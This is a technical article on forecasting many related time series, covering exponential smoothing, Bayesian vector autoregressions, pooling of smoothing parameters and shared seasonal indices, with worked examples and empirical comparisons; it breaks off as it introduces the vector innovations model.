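# Vector exponential smoothing and Bayesian vector autoregressions for forecasting many related series

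## The problem of forecasting many related series, and the two basic models

A time series is a set of measurements taken at regular intervals, such as monthly sales, quarterly output or daily visitor numbers. Forecasters usually have several. A retailer has a series for every product, a tourist board has one for every country its visitors come from, and a central bank follows a hundred or more indicators of the same economy. A forecaster can fit a separate model to each series, or fit one model to all of them so that the history of one series can improve the forecast of another.

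Vector exponential smoothing and Bayesian vector autoregressions both forecast the series jointly. Vector exponential smoothing starts with a small model for each series and links some of the models' parts. A vector autoregression instead lets every series depend on the past of every other. This usually creates far too many links to estimate, so the Bayesian version pulls most of them towards zero.

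A company might sell 20 kitchen appliances and want to forecast next year's sales of each from ten years of monthly data, which is 120 months and 2,400 numbers. Most of the products probably sell best in December, so they may share a seasonal pattern. Demand may also shift at a similar speed for all of them, in which case a surprise in toaster sales should change the toaster forecast about as much as a similar surprise in kettle sales changes the kettle forecast. A warehouse strike would cut sales of every product in the same month. Mixer sales may also rise or fall a month or two before sales of mixer attachments, so this month's mixer sales would help predict next month's attachment sales.

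Müller and Watson (2025), in *Forecasting Related Time Series*, sort the links between series into two kinds. Series can follow similar processes, which lets a forecaster borrow information across them when estimating parameters, or they can be correlated, which lets the forecaster use leads and lags. In the journal version (2026), series count as related if either condition holds. Umbrella sales in Oslo and Wellington, for example, might follow similar processes without being correlated.

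### Exponential smoothing, one series at a time

Robert Brown, an analyst for the US Navy, devised exponential smoothing in 1944 to track submarines, and in the 1950s he turned it to the demand for spare parts, as Gardner (2005) recounts in *Exponential smoothing*. The Navy liked it because it needed less stored data than a moving average. In its simplest form the method keeps one number per item, the level $\ell_t$, which is a running estimate of where the series now stands. The level is also the forecast for next month. When next month's sales $y_t$ come in, the forecaster computes the error and moves the level by a fraction α of it:

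$$e_t = y_t - \ell_{t-1}, \qquad \ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \alpha e_t .$$

The fraction α is the smoothing parameter. With α = 0.3 and a starting level of 100, three months go like this:

| Month | Forecast | Sales | Error | New level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | +10 | 103 |
| 2 | 103 | 98 | −5 | 101.5 |
| 3 | 101.5 | 105 | +3.5 | 102.55 |

The forecast for month 4 is 102.55, and so is the forecast for every later month, since nothing in the model gives a reason to expect a rise or a fall. Unrolling the recursion shows where the name comes from. The final level puts a weight of 0.3 on month 3, 0.21 on month 2, 0.147 on month 1 and the remaining 0.343 on the starting level. Each weight on a month's sales is 0.7 times the weight on the month after it. (After three months the starting level still counts for a third of the forecast. After 120 it counts for nothing, though with a small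 α it can matter for years.)

With α = 0, the level never changes and the forecast is a fixed mean, whereas with α = 1, the level always equals the latest observation.

Holt, working independently of Brown in the 1950s, added a trend. The model now carries a slope $b_t$ as well, and the same error corrects both:

$$e_t = y_t - (\ell_{t-1} + b_{t-1}), \quad \ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + b_{t-1} + \alpha e_t, \quad b_t = b_{t-1} + \beta e_t .$$

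Suppose the level is 100, the slope is 2, α = 0.3 and β = 0.1. The forecast for the next month is 102. If sales are 107, the error is 5, the level becomes 103.5 and the slope becomes 2.5. This one month raises the forecast for the month two years later by 13.5 units, from 150 to 163.5, mostly because the increase in slope is multiplied by the 24-month horizon.

Damping deals with this. A damped trend multiplies the slope by a factor φ below one each period, so the forecast $h$ months ahead is

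$$\hat y_{t+h} = \ell_t + (\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)\, b_t .$$

With φ = 0.9, the slope of 2.5 adds 20.7 units over 24 months instead of 60, and it can never add more than 22.5. Gardner reviewed the research on how to choose among smoothing methods, found it inconclusive, and judged that applying a damped trend to every series was still hard to beat.

Seasonality comes as a set of seasonal indices, one per month. An additive index is an amount: December is worth 40 units more than the level. A multiplicative index is a ratio: December is 1.4 times the level. At a level of 100 both give 140, but if the product grows to a level of 200 the additive forecast for December is 240 and the multiplicative one 280. For the additive case without trend, the forecast is $\ell_{t-1} + s_{t-12}$, and each December's error corrects the December index by a fraction γ, just as α corrects the level:

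$$s_t = s_{t-12} + \gamma e_t .$$

In the multiplicative method, the forecaster divides the error by the seasonal index before correcting the level, and by the level before correcting the index, to keep the corrections in proportion. The twelve monthly indices initially average 0 in the additive method and 1 in the multiplicative method, so any eleven of them determine the twelfth. Each method updates only one index a month, so the average then drifts. In the additive method this drift does not harm the forecasts, because the bias in the level offsets the bias in the indices.

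*7.4 A taxonomy of exponential smoothing methods*, part of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, presents a grid of nine methods that combine three kinds of trend (none, additive, damped) with three kinds of seasonality (none, additive, multiplicative).

### The innovations state space form

The smoothing method described so far gives only a point forecast. It provides no estimate of how wrong that forecast might be, and no principled way to choose α or decide whether to include a trend. Forecasters used smoothing in this form for decades. *Forecasting with Exponential Smoothing* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2008) traces the framework that added likelihoods, prediction intervals and model selection to two papers published in 1997 and 2002.

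The step itself is small. Treat the error as a random draw $\varepsilon_t$, usually from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ², and read the updating equations as an account of how the data arise:

$$y_t = \ell_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \alpha \varepsilon_t .$$

The draw $\varepsilon_t$ is the innovation, the part of this month's sales that last month's information could not predict. A share α of it persists in the level and the rest is gone by next month. Trend and seasonality fit the same mould. If the vector $x_t$ holds the level, slope and seasonal indices, every additive method has the form

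$$y_t = w'x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad x_t = F x_{t-1} + g\,\varepsilon_t ,$$

where $w$ picks out the components that make up the forecast, $F$ carries them forward a month, and $g$ holds the smoothing parameters.

Now the likelihood comes almost for free. Given a starting state and values for the parameters, the forecaster can run through the data and compute every innovation in turn, exactly as in the table above. Because the innovations are independent, the probability density of the whole series is the product of their separate densities. *Linear Innovations State Space Models*, a chapter of the 2008 book, gives the normal case:

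$$p(y \mid x_0) = (2\pi\sigma^2)^{-n/2} \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^n \varepsilon_t^2/\sigma^2\Big).$$

Maximising the likelihood over α and the starting level is equivalent to minimising the sum of squared one-step errors. Forecasters can also use the likelihood to compare models of different sizes fairly, through criteria such as the AIC that penalise each extra parameter. With 20 products, for example, they can compare a model with a single shared α to one with a separate α for each product.

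Intervals follow from the same equations. The error of a forecast made $h$ months ahead consists of the innovation in the target month plus the share α of every innovation in between, so its variance is

$$\sigma^2\,[1 + (h-1)\alpha^2].$$

With σ = 10 and α = 0.3, a 95 per cent interval is ±19.6 units for next month and ±27.6 for twelve months ahead. With α = 1, the twelve-month interval would be ±67.9. These calculations assume that α and σ are known and the model is correct, so intervals built this way tend to be somewhat too narrow in practice. The errors may also grow with the level, in which case the interval should widen as the level rises. OTexts' *8.5 Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing* pairs each method with an additive-error and a multiplicative-error model, which have the same point forecasts but different intervals.

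### The random walk and the vector autoregression

Setting α = 1 turns simple exponential smoothing into the random walk,

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t ,$$

whose best forecast is the latest value. Adding a constant to the right-hand side gives a random walk with drift, which rises or falls by the same expected step each period. It looks too crude to bother with, but for many economic series it is hard to improve on, and it does two jobs in this field: it is the usual benchmark, and it is the point towards which Bayesian vector autoregressions pull their estimates.

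A vector autoregression, or VAR, has no level or slope. It regresses each series on past values of itself and of all the others. For two products and one lag,

$$y_{1,t} = c_1 + \phi_{11}\,y_{1,t-1} + \phi_{12}\,y_{2,t-1} + \varepsilon_{1,t},$$
$$y_{2,t} = c_2 + \phi_{21}\,y_{1,t-1} + \phi_{22}\,y_{2,t-1} + \varepsilon_{2,t}.$$

If product 1 is the mixer and product 2 the attachment, $\phi_{21}$ is the effect of last month's mixer sales on this month's attachment sales. The innovations $\varepsilon_{1,t}$ and $\varepsilon_{2,t}$ may be correlated within a month. To forecast two months ahead, the forecaster puts the one-month forecasts on the right-hand side, then repeats this for longer horizons. A VAR suits series in which a shock to one later affects others. *MACROCAST* (2026), a work on real-time economic forecasting, cites a long literature in which VARs capture the leads and lags between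 economic variables well.

The drawback is the number of coefficients. With $K$ series and $p$ lags, each equation has one constant and $pK$ lag coefficients. For the 20 appliances, a forecaster needs 12 lags to include the same month of the previous year. Each equation then has 1 + 12 × 20 = 241 coefficients, for a total of 4,820, but there are only 2,400 observations.

Smoothing the same products with a level, additive seasonality and common smoothing parameters needs one α, one γ and 20 starting levels. If the products share their seasonal indices there are 11 more starting values, 33 numbers in total. If each product keeps its own, there are 220 more, and the total is 242, about what the VAR needs for toasters alone. (Either model also needs variances for the innovations, and covariances if the errors are to be correlated: 210 numbers for 20 series.)

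### Why least squares overfits

Comparing 4,820 coefficients with 2,400 observations somewhat understates the VAR's problem, because least squares estimates it one equation at a time. The first 12 months serve only as lags, so each equation has 108 usable months for its 241 coefficients. *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting* (Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo, 2026) describes what happens as coefficients are added to a regression. Least squares has one solution when there are fewer coefficients than observations, and it fits every observation perfectly when the two numbers are equal. When there are more coefficients than observations, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit perfectly, and the data provide no basis for choosing among them.

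So cut the lags. This helps less than one might hope, because trouble starts well before the perfect fit. Suppose the true innovation variance is 1 and, to make the arithmetic easy, the predictors are independent normal draws. (Lagged sales aren't, so these are rough figures for the appliances.)

| Lags | Coefficients per equation | Usable months | Expected squared error in the fitted data | Expected squared error on new data |
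|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 119 | 0.82 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 61 | 117 | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 101 | 115 | 0.12 | 8.8 |

The five-lag VAR looks seven times as accurate as the one-lag VAR on the data used to fit it, but is seven times worse on other data. It overfits because least squares uses the extra coefficients to reproduce the noise of those particular months. Each extra predictor improves the fit even if it is unrelated to the series, which is why Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, warn against confusing goodness of fit with forecastability.

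Correlated predictors add a further difficulty. *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions* (2026) describes strong collinearity, across variables and across lags, as the rule in large VARs. If toaster and kettle sales have always moved together, a coefficient of 0.2 on toasters fits almost as well by least squares as coefficients of 2.0 on toasters and −1.8 on kettles. The two sets of coefficients give similar forecasts only while sales of the two products keep moving together.

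Forecast error can fall again when predictors are added beyond the number needed to fit the data perfectly. Carriero and colleagues tested this on four US series (inflation, personal income, industrial production and unemployment), each time choosing the smallest coefficients that fit perfectly once that point was passed. The error rose sharply near the point of perfect fit, then fell and settled. But this works well only when a few common movements carry the signal, the remaining variation is spread evenly over many small directions, and the predictors vastly outnumber the observations. Economic datasets are too small for that, let alone data on 20 appliances. Carriero and colleagues therefore generated synthetic copies of the data, and they proved that as the number of copies grows, the procedure becomes a ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients. The resulting method beat a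 standard factor model on 92 to 99 per cent of monthly series. This hardly supports leaving a VAR unrestricted, since the very large model forecasts well because of an implicit penalty on its coefficients.

### Shrinkage and pooling

That penalty is a form of shrinkage, which means pulling estimates towards a chosen value, adding some bias in return for less sampling error. Suppose the true effect of kettles on toasters is 0.05 and least squares estimates it with a standard error of 0.2. The expected squared error of the estimate is 0.04. Setting the coefficient to zero introduces bias, but the squared error is only 0.0025, one-sixteenth as large. A VAR with 4,820 coefficients has thousands that are similarly small and imprecisely estimated.

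Bayesian estimation does the pulling by degrees. The forecaster states a prior for a coefficient, with mean $m$ and variance τ², and combines it with an estimate $\hat b$ whose sampling variance is $v$. If both are normal the result is a weighted average:

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+v}\,\hat b + \frac{v}{\tau^2+v}\,m .$$

A precise estimate barely moves, while an imprecise one moves most of the way to $m$. For VARs, the best-known choice of $m$ comes from the Minnesota prior, which centres each series on a random walk. But a prior tight enough to suppress the useless coefficients also shrinks the few that really are large. *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions* is one of many attempts to shrink small coefficients heavily while leaving large ones nearly unchanged.

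Pooling pulls each series' estimate towards a value that comes from the other series. Suppose the toaster data alone give an estimate of α = 0.6 with a standard error of 0.2, while α across the 20 products averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With no pooling, the toaster's α stays at 0.6, and with complete pooling, every product gets 0.3. Partial pooling applies the formula above, which gives the toaster's own estimate a weight of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2 and results in α = 0.36. *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) takes another middle course, sorting the series into groups and pooling completely within each. Pooling can also be combined with shrinkage towards zero. In VARs, Prüser and Blagov got better forecasts from the combination than from either method alone.

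Montero-Manso and Hyndman, in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (2020), argue that pooling does not, in principle, require similar series, because a flexible enough model with one set of parameters for the whole collection can reproduce the forecasts of separate models. They found pooled linear autoregressions, with more lags than a single series could support, competitive on quite mixed collections. Smoothing with one shared α is about as inflexible as a pooled model can be, so the similarity of the series still matters there.

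### Measuring accuracy

Because fit is no guide to forecast accuracy, forecasters leave the last part of the data out of estimation and test their forecasts against it. For the appliances, they might estimate on the first 108 months and compare their forecasts for the last 12, the hold-out sample, with the actual values. The result for a single year may be due to chance, so it is better to repeat the test from several starting dates. A forecaster who tries 30 versions of a model and reports the one with the lowest hold-out error has in effect fitted the model to the hold-out sample. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) describes the usual remedy, which is to choose among models on one stretch of data (the validation set) and measure the chosen model's error on another (the test set).

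An average error of 50 units may be excellent for kettles but dreadful for waffle irons, so errors need to be scaled before they can be compared across products. One way is to divide each error by the actual value. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which averages the absolute size of these ratios, is common in business, but it becomes extremely large when sales are near zero. Another way is to divide by the error of a naive forecast, usually the random walk or, for seasonal data, the value in the same month last year. If the ratio uses root mean squared errors (RMSE) from the same hold-out months, 0.90 means the model's RMSE was ten per cent lower than the benchmark's, and anything above 1 means the model was less accurate than the benchmark.

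Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed dividing instead by the average absolute error of one-step random-walk forecasts within the estimation data. This scaled error, the MASE, is finite for nearly any series and can be averaged across products. A MASE of 2 means the errors were about twice those of a one-step naive forecast in the estimation data. That may be respectable for forecasts a year ahead, because a naive forecast a year ahead would also have done much worse than one a month ahead.

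The basic check on forecast intervals is coverage, the share of held-out values that fall inside them. Twelve months of data on 20 products give 240 values, and 95 per cent intervals should contain about 228 of them. If they contain only 190, the intervals are too narrow. Intervals can achieve high coverage just by being very wide, so their width matters too. One warehouse strike can push all 20 products outside their intervals at once, so the 240 values are much weaker evidence than 240 independent trials.

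### Three channels of sharing

When a joint model beats separate ones, there are three channels through which the improvement can have come. All of them fit into one pair of smoothing equations for two products, here without trend or season:

$$y_{1,t} = \ell_{1,t-1} + \varepsilon_{1,t}, \qquad \ell_{1,t} = \ell_{1,t-1} + \alpha_1 \varepsilon_{1,t} + g_{12}\,\varepsilon_{2,t},$$

with the same pair for product 2, subscripts swapped.

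If $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2$, the products share a parameter but can still be completely independent of each other. Each forecast uses only that product's own past, and the other product only helps to estimate $\alpha$. *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (2022) notes that, in general, estimating parameters jointly implies nothing about whether the series depend on each other. Shared seasonal indices work the same way, and sharing parameters probably helps most when histories are short or noisy.

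If $\varepsilon_{1,t}$ and $\varepsilon_{2,t}$ tend to have the same sign, the products have correlated errors. Once the parameters are known, the correlation does not improve next month's point forecasts, because both errors arrive at the same time and neither helps to predict the other. But it greatly affects the uncertainty of totals. If each of the 20 products has an error with standard deviation 10, the error of their summed forecast has a standard deviation of 45 when the errors are independent and 145 when every pair has a correlation of 0.5. A company that assumes independence when it plans warehouse space will therefore set aside too little. When one product's figure is published before another's, the correlation also helps to predict the later figure, and it can make the parameter estimates more precise.

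Lagged effects are present when $g_{12}$ is not zero, because a surprise in product 2 this month then changes the forecast for product 1 next month. (The α's and $g$'s form the persistence matrix.) In a VAR, the coefficients $\phi_{12}$ and $\phi_{21}$ produce these effects. Two products that share a single level also have lagged effects, since an error in either one changes the forecast for both. An ordinary VAR allows lagged effects and correlated errors but has no shared parameters, because every equation has its own 241 coefficients. Smoothing with only a common α has a shared parameter but no lagged effects or correlated errors.

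Telling the channels apart requires switching them on separately, which few studies do. Müller and Watson come close in an early version of their work from May 2025. They began with a separate 12-lag autoregression for each series, estimated by least squares, and then added features step by step. The figures are RMSEs relative to that starting point, for forecasts of the average over the next 1, 3 and 6 months.

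| Model | Employment, 50 US states | Industrial production, 16 European countries | US inflation, 17 sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each series shrunk on its own | 0.97 / 0.99 / 1.02 | 0.98 / 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.96 / 0.96 / 0.97 |
| Shrunk towards common values | 0.95 / 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.98 / 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.96 / 0.98 / 1.01 |
| Plus outliers and changing volatility and parameters | 0.93 / 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.96 |
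| Plus a common factor | 0.90 / 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.95 / 0.96 / 0.96 |

The top row and the row below it differ only in whether the parameters are pooled across series. For the states, pooling reduced the error by two points at one month and by six points at six months, where shrinking each state separately had done slightly worse than least squares. Adding a common factor, a movement shared by all the series, brings in both correlated errors and lagged effects, and it reduced the error by another three points at the shorter horizons. In Europe, pooling changed nothing, but the factor still helped. For the inflation sectors, pooling made the six-month forecasts worse, from 0.97 to 1.01, and the factor added nothing. Pooling presumably worked better for the states because fifty state labour markets are more alike than the prices of petrol, rent and haircuts.

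## Product families and telephone data: early evidence for shared smoothing and shared seasonality

Forecasters were pooling across series well before full vector models came into use. In the early work, they mostly shared either the smoothing parameters or the seasonal indices and otherwise treated each series separately, which makes it easier to see where a gain came from.

### One set of smoothing parameters for 261 telephone series

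*Generalising about univariate forecasting methods* (Fildes, Hibon and colleagues, 1998) tested Holt's method and the damped trend on monthly counts of telephone circuits. Each of the 261 series covered one type of circuit in one locality of a single US state, ran for 71 months and had no seasonality. About two thirds fell steadily. Fildes and colleagues forecast up to 18 months ahead from five starting points between month 23 and month 53, and measured accuracy by MAPE.

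They also compared ways of setting the smoothing parameters. Re-optimising at each starting point beat optimising once at month 23, which beat using fixed values from the literature. But fixed values did well if they came from a cross-section of the telephone series. Chen, Boylan and Svetunkov (2023) go further in *Cross-Learning with Short Seasonal Time Series*, reporting that for both methods, common smoothing parameters for level and trend beat individually optimised ones, even though the common values were not optimal.

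For the damped trend, some of the advantage of common parameter values may have come from poor individual fits. With individually fitted parameters, the MAPE averaged over all 18 horizons was 8.05 per cent for Holt's method and 9.72 per cent for the damped trend. Gardner and Diaz-Saiz (2008), in *Exponential smoothing in the telecommunications data*, reran both. They could reproduce the damped-trend figure only with an old program that searched a coarse grid of parameter values, and a proper search on the same data reduced it to 7.82 per cent. The new search gave 8.10 per cent for Holt's method, no better than before, so poor fits don't explain the advantage there.

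The rerun also provides a stronger argument for sharing, though Gardner and Diaz-Saiz did not make it. Their best smoothing method was simple smoothing with a constant drift, which is Holt's method with β = 0 for every series. After they removed misleading early data and fitted to absolute errors, Holt's method had a MAPE of 7.37 per cent with a separate β for each series and 6.23 per cent with β = 0 for all of them. The best method in the original study, a random walk with a drift based on the median monthly change, had a MAPE of 6.19 per cent.

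Short histories make estimates of individual parameters unreliable. In simple smoothing with a true α of 0.3, 23 months of data give an estimate with a standard error of roughly 0.15. An error of that size in α does little harm, since using 0.45 instead of 0.3 raises the squared error of one-month forecasts by only about 3 per cent. An error in β matters more because the effect of a wrong slope grows with the forecast horizon.

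Taylor (2011), in *Multi-item Sales Forecasting with Total and Split Exponential Smoothing*, found much the same with 1,849 monthly sales series from a publisher. The method smooths the yearly total and each month's share of it, with one parameter for the total and one for the shares. Using the medians of the individually optimised values, 0.48 and 0.24, for every title was slightly more accurate than using each title's own values. Beyond six months ahead, the best pair was 0.7 and 0.1, which a supermarket company had chosen by judgement for its daily sales. Taylor suggests this is because the optimisation minimised one-month errors, which may be the wrong target for a forecast a year ahead. If so, common values can outperform individual ones partly because the individual ones were fitted to the wrong horizon.

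### Seasonal indices from a product family

Seasonal indices are harder to estimate than α because monthly data has eleven free indices, and each gets only one new observation a year. In *Forecasting seasonal demand* (2003), van Donselaar modelled the effect on Winters' method (also called Holt-Winters), which adds seasonal indices to Holt's method. Forecasts get worse with larger assortments, which make demand for each product relatively noisier, and with shorter product lives, which leave fewer years of data for estimating the indices. Estimating the indices from a product family's total demand helped most when demand was very uncertain or, in inventory systems, when lead times were long.

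Boylan, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Formation of Seasonal Groups and Application of Seasonal Indices*, trace two simple ways to estimate seasonal indices for a product family to Dalhart in 1974 and Withycombe in 1989. Dalhart estimated indices for each product and averaged them. Withycombe, in *Forecasting with combined seasonal indices*, added up the sales of the product line first and estimated one set of indices from the total, so big sellers count for more. Suppose kettles sell 1,000 a month with a December index of 1.2, and waffle irons sell 100 with an index of 1.6. Dalhart's family index is 1.40 and Withycombe's is 1.24, both too low for waffle irons.

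Dekker, van Donselaar and Ouwehand (2004), in *How to use aggregation and combined forecasting to improve seasonal demand forecasts*, built shared seasonality into Winters' method. Each item kept its own level and trend, while the seasonal indices came from its product family and continued to be updated. They used sales data for 56 items in three product families from two Dutch wholesalers, one of food and one of electrochemical products. The new methods were more accurate than the standard one, and the average reduction in mean squared error (MSE) was three times as large as in earlier studies of common seasonal patterns.

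That multiple is hard to interpret. The earlier studies used other products, and if the wholesalers' items were noisier or had shorter histories, family indices had more error to remove. Dekker and colleagues also combined forecasts, so pooled seasonality may not explain all of the improvement.

### The common seasonal component

Ouwehand, Hyndman and colleagues (2007), in *A state space model for exponential smoothing with group seasonality*, supplied the statistical model behind this method. Items have their own levels and trends but share one multiplicative seasonal component. For item $i$ in month $t$, write $f_{i,t}$ for the forecast and $r_{i,t}$ for the error as a fraction of the forecast:

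$$f_{i,t} = (\ell_{i,t-1}+b_{i,t-1})\,s_{t-12}, \qquad r_{i,t} = \frac{y_{i,t}-f_{i,t}}{f_{i,t}} .$$

The updating equations are then

$$\ell_{i,t} = (\ell_{i,t-1}+b_{i,t-1})(1+\alpha_i r_{i,t}), \qquad b_{i,t} = b_{i,t-1}+\beta_i(\ell_{i,t-1}+b_{i,t-1})\,r_{i,t},$$

$$s_t = s_{t-12}\Big(1+\gamma\sum_i w_i\, r_{i,t}\Big),$$

where the weights $w_i$ add up to one. The seasonal index $s$ has no subscript for the item, and it responds to a weighted average of everyone's errors. With only one item in the family, the model reduces to Holt-Winters.

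For example, the three products in a family might share a December index of 1.40 one year, with α = 0.2, β = 0.05 and γ = 0.3.

| Product | Old level and slope | Forecast | Sales | Relative error | New level | New slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettles | 198, +2 | 280 | 308 | +10% | 204 | +3 |
| Toasters | 101, −1 | 140 | 133 | −5% | 99 | −1.25 |
| Waffle irons | 50, 0 | 70 | 91 | +30% | 53 | +0.75 |

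For kettles, the old level plus the slope is 200, and multiplying by the shared index of 1.40 gives the forecast of 280. Actual sales are 10 per cent above the forecast, so the level rises by 0.2 × 10 = 2 per cent, to 204. With equal weights, the average relative error of the three products is 11.7 per cent, and the shared index becomes 1.40 × (1 + 0.3 × 0.117) = 1.449.

If each product had kept its own December index, the indices would now be 1.442 for kettles, 1.379 for toasters and 1.526 for waffle irons. Instead, the toaster forecast for next December uses a higher index, although toasters have just sold less than expected. This lagged effect between products gives the persistence matrix nonzero off-diagonal entries. The effect takes a year to appear because the forecasts for January to November use other indices.

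The index also depends on the weights. If products are weighted by the size of their forecasts, the waffle irons' good month counts for less and the index becomes 1.436. RDocumentation's *gsi* describes a function in the R package smooth that uses equal weights by default. The function also works with the logarithms of sales, which turns the multiplicative index into an additive one and makes the model much easier to handle.

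Ouwehand and colleagues ran simulations to find when a model with the shared component forecasts more accurately than Holt-Winters. A simplified version of the problem shows most of the mechanism.

### When pooling helps and when it hurts

Suppose monthly sales vary randomly by 20 per cent around their expected value, and we have two years of data. If the level is known, a product's own December index is the average of two noisy Decembers, so its standard error is 0.20/√2 = 0.14. Averaging the index over ten products with independent noise divides this error by √10, giving about 0.045.

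But the forecaster wants the index for toasters, and the family index is slightly wrong for toasters even when estimated perfectly. Let the true indices of the products vary around the family value with standard deviation τ, let $v$ be the variance of one product's own estimate (0.02 here), $m$ the number of products and ρ the correlation between the noise in any two of them. The expected squared error of the pooled index, for a typical product, is

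$$v\left[\frac1m+\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)\rho\right]+\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)\tau^2 .$$

With ten products, its square root comes out as follows.

| True variation between products (τ) | Own index | Pooled, independent noise | Pooled, noise correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.141 | 0.045 | 0.105 |
| 0.05 | 0.141 | 0.065 | 0.115 |
| 0.10 | 0.141 | 0.105 | 0.141 |
| 0.15 | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.177 |

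When τ is 0.05, pooling more than halves the error of the index. Once τ exceeds 0.14, the standard error of a product's own index, pooling is less accurate than using that index alone. This break-even point does not depend on the number of products, because setting the formula equal to $v$ gives τ² = (1 − ρ)$v$. A larger family increases both the gain from pooling below that point and the loss above it.

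Correlated noise changes the value of τ above which pooling loses. At a correlation of 0.5, that value is 0.10. Correlated noise, such as the effect of a warehouse strike in December, would not average out across the products.

The gain in the sales forecast is smaller than the gain in the index, because next December's sales will still vary by 20 per cent whatever index the forecaster uses. With τ = 0.05 and independent noise, the typical forecast error falls from 24.5 to 21.0 per cent of the level, a reduction of about 14 per cent. Given ten years of data instead of two, the reduction is under 2 per cent. (Partial pooling by a hierarchical prior would give an index between the two.)

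### Chen and Boylan's rules

These calculations treat all products as equally noisy. Chen and Boylan (2007), in *Use of individual and group seasonal indices in subaggregate demand forecasting*, worked out what to do when they are not. In their additive model, each product has a constant mean, fixed seasonal indices and independent noise, and the products share the same true indices. Group indices then give a product more accurate forecasts if

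$$\sigma_i^2 > \frac{\sigma_A^2}{m^2},$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the product's own noise and $\sigma_A^2$ is the variance of the noise in the family total. For multiplicative indices estimated from the total, the comparison is between squared coefficients of variation, meaning variances relative to the squared mean.

Suppose nine products have noise with a standard deviation of 20 units and a tenth has only 5. The total has a variance of 9 × 400 + 25 = 3,625, and dividing by 100, the square of the number of products, gives 36.25. Each of the nine noisier products has a variance of 400, which is above 36.25, so it should use the group indices. The tenth has a variance of 25, so it should keep its own, even though all ten share the same true seasonal pattern. Averaging in the other nine would make its indices worse, but its sales can still help to form the group indices for the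 rest.

Correlated noise changes the threshold because $\sigma_A^2$ then includes the covariances. If the noise in every pair of these ten products has a correlation of 0.5, the threshold rises from 36 to 189, and a product needs a standard deviation above 13.8 units, rather than 6.0, before the group indices help it. Negative correlation lowers the threshold. For example, two colours of the same kettle may take sales from each other, so that much of their noise cancels in the total.

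Boylan and colleagues then dropped the assumption that the true indices are identical. With $r$ years of data and $q$ periods in a year, the expected squared forecast errors for product $i$ in period $h$ are

$$\text{own: } \sigma_i^2\Big(1+\frac1r\Big), \qquad \text{group: } \sigma_i^2\Big(1+\frac1{qr}\Big)+\frac{q-1}{qrm^2}\,\sigma_A^2+(S_{ih}-\bar S_h)^2 ,$$

where $S_{ih}$ is the product's true index and $\bar S_h$ is the group average. The last term is the price of a mismatch. For ten equally noisy products with two years of monthly data and independent noise of 20 per cent, these formulas put the break-even τ at 0.135. It is a little below 0.141 because a forecast from group indices also needs an estimate of the product's own mean. Summed over the year and the products, the mismatch term is also the quantity that K-means clustering minimises, which gives a forecaster without natural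 product families a way to form them.

Boylan and colleagues tried this on 218 monthly series from a lighting company. They estimated on four years of data and forecast the fifth, using multiplicative seasonal indices and a plain average of past sales as the level. They used the company's own seven product groups and formed seven more by K-means clustering and another seven by average-linkage clustering. The symmetric MAPE in the table divides each error by the average of forecast and actual sales. The relative MSE is a geometric average over the products, with each product's own seasonal indices as the benchmark.

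| Seasonal indices | Symmetric MAPE, 1 month | Symmetric MAPE, 9 months | Relative MSE, 1 month | Relative MSE, 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | 50.43 | 54.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Group, company's groups | 49.29 | 56.70 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Group, K-means | 48.98 | 56.19 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Group, average linkage | 49.15 | 57.39 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Own or group for each product, K-means | 48.51 | 51.84 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

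At one month ahead, group indices win on both measures. A relative MSE of 0.81 corresponds to errors about 10 per cent smaller, a useful gain for products with four full years of history. At nine months, the symmetric MAPE is worse with group indices than with own ones, so the conclusion of Boylan and colleagues that grouping is superior overall seems too strong. (There are only four nine-month forecasts per product, which makes that column rather noisy.)

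The choice of groups hardly mattered. Average linkage put 209 of the 218 products into a single group, so it used nearly the same seasonal pattern for the whole catalogue, yet its forecasts one month ahead were as accurate as those based on the company's own groups. This is presumably because sales of all kinds of lamps rise when the evenings get dark.

The bottom row is weaker evidence for mixing the two kinds of index than it appears. Boylan and colleagues gave each product whichever index had the lower forecasting MSE, apparently over the same months on which they then reported accuracy rather than on a separate validation set. Their check of the theoretical rules provides better support, because the rules correctly predicted the more accurate index for a very high share of products, in many cases all of them. In *Empirical evidence on individual, group and shrinkage seasonal indices*,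 Chen and Boylan also found that their rules gave more accurate forecasts than published rules for choosing between shrinkage methods. Chen and colleagues have since automated the choice of what to share and tested this on Walmart department sales.

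## Exchange rates and macroeconomic series: vector exponential smoothing tested against vector autoregressions

The family seasonal model links products only through the indices they share. In a more general model, an error in any series can adjust the level or trend of any other. De Silva, Hyndman and Snyder (2010), in *The vector innovations structural time series framework*, described such a model and compared its forecasts with those of VARs on economic data, where one series may well move before another.

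### The general vector model

The equations are those of a single series in innovations form, with matrices in place of the weights:

$$y_t = Hx_{t-1} + e_t, \qquad x_t = Fx_{t-1} + Ae_t .$$

For 20 products, $y_t$ holds the 20 sales figures for the month, $e_t$ holds the 20 innovations, and $x_t$ holds all the levels and slopes. The matrix $H$ replaces $w$, and the persistence matrix $A$ converts the innovations into corrections to $x_t$. The basic versions differ in their trend.

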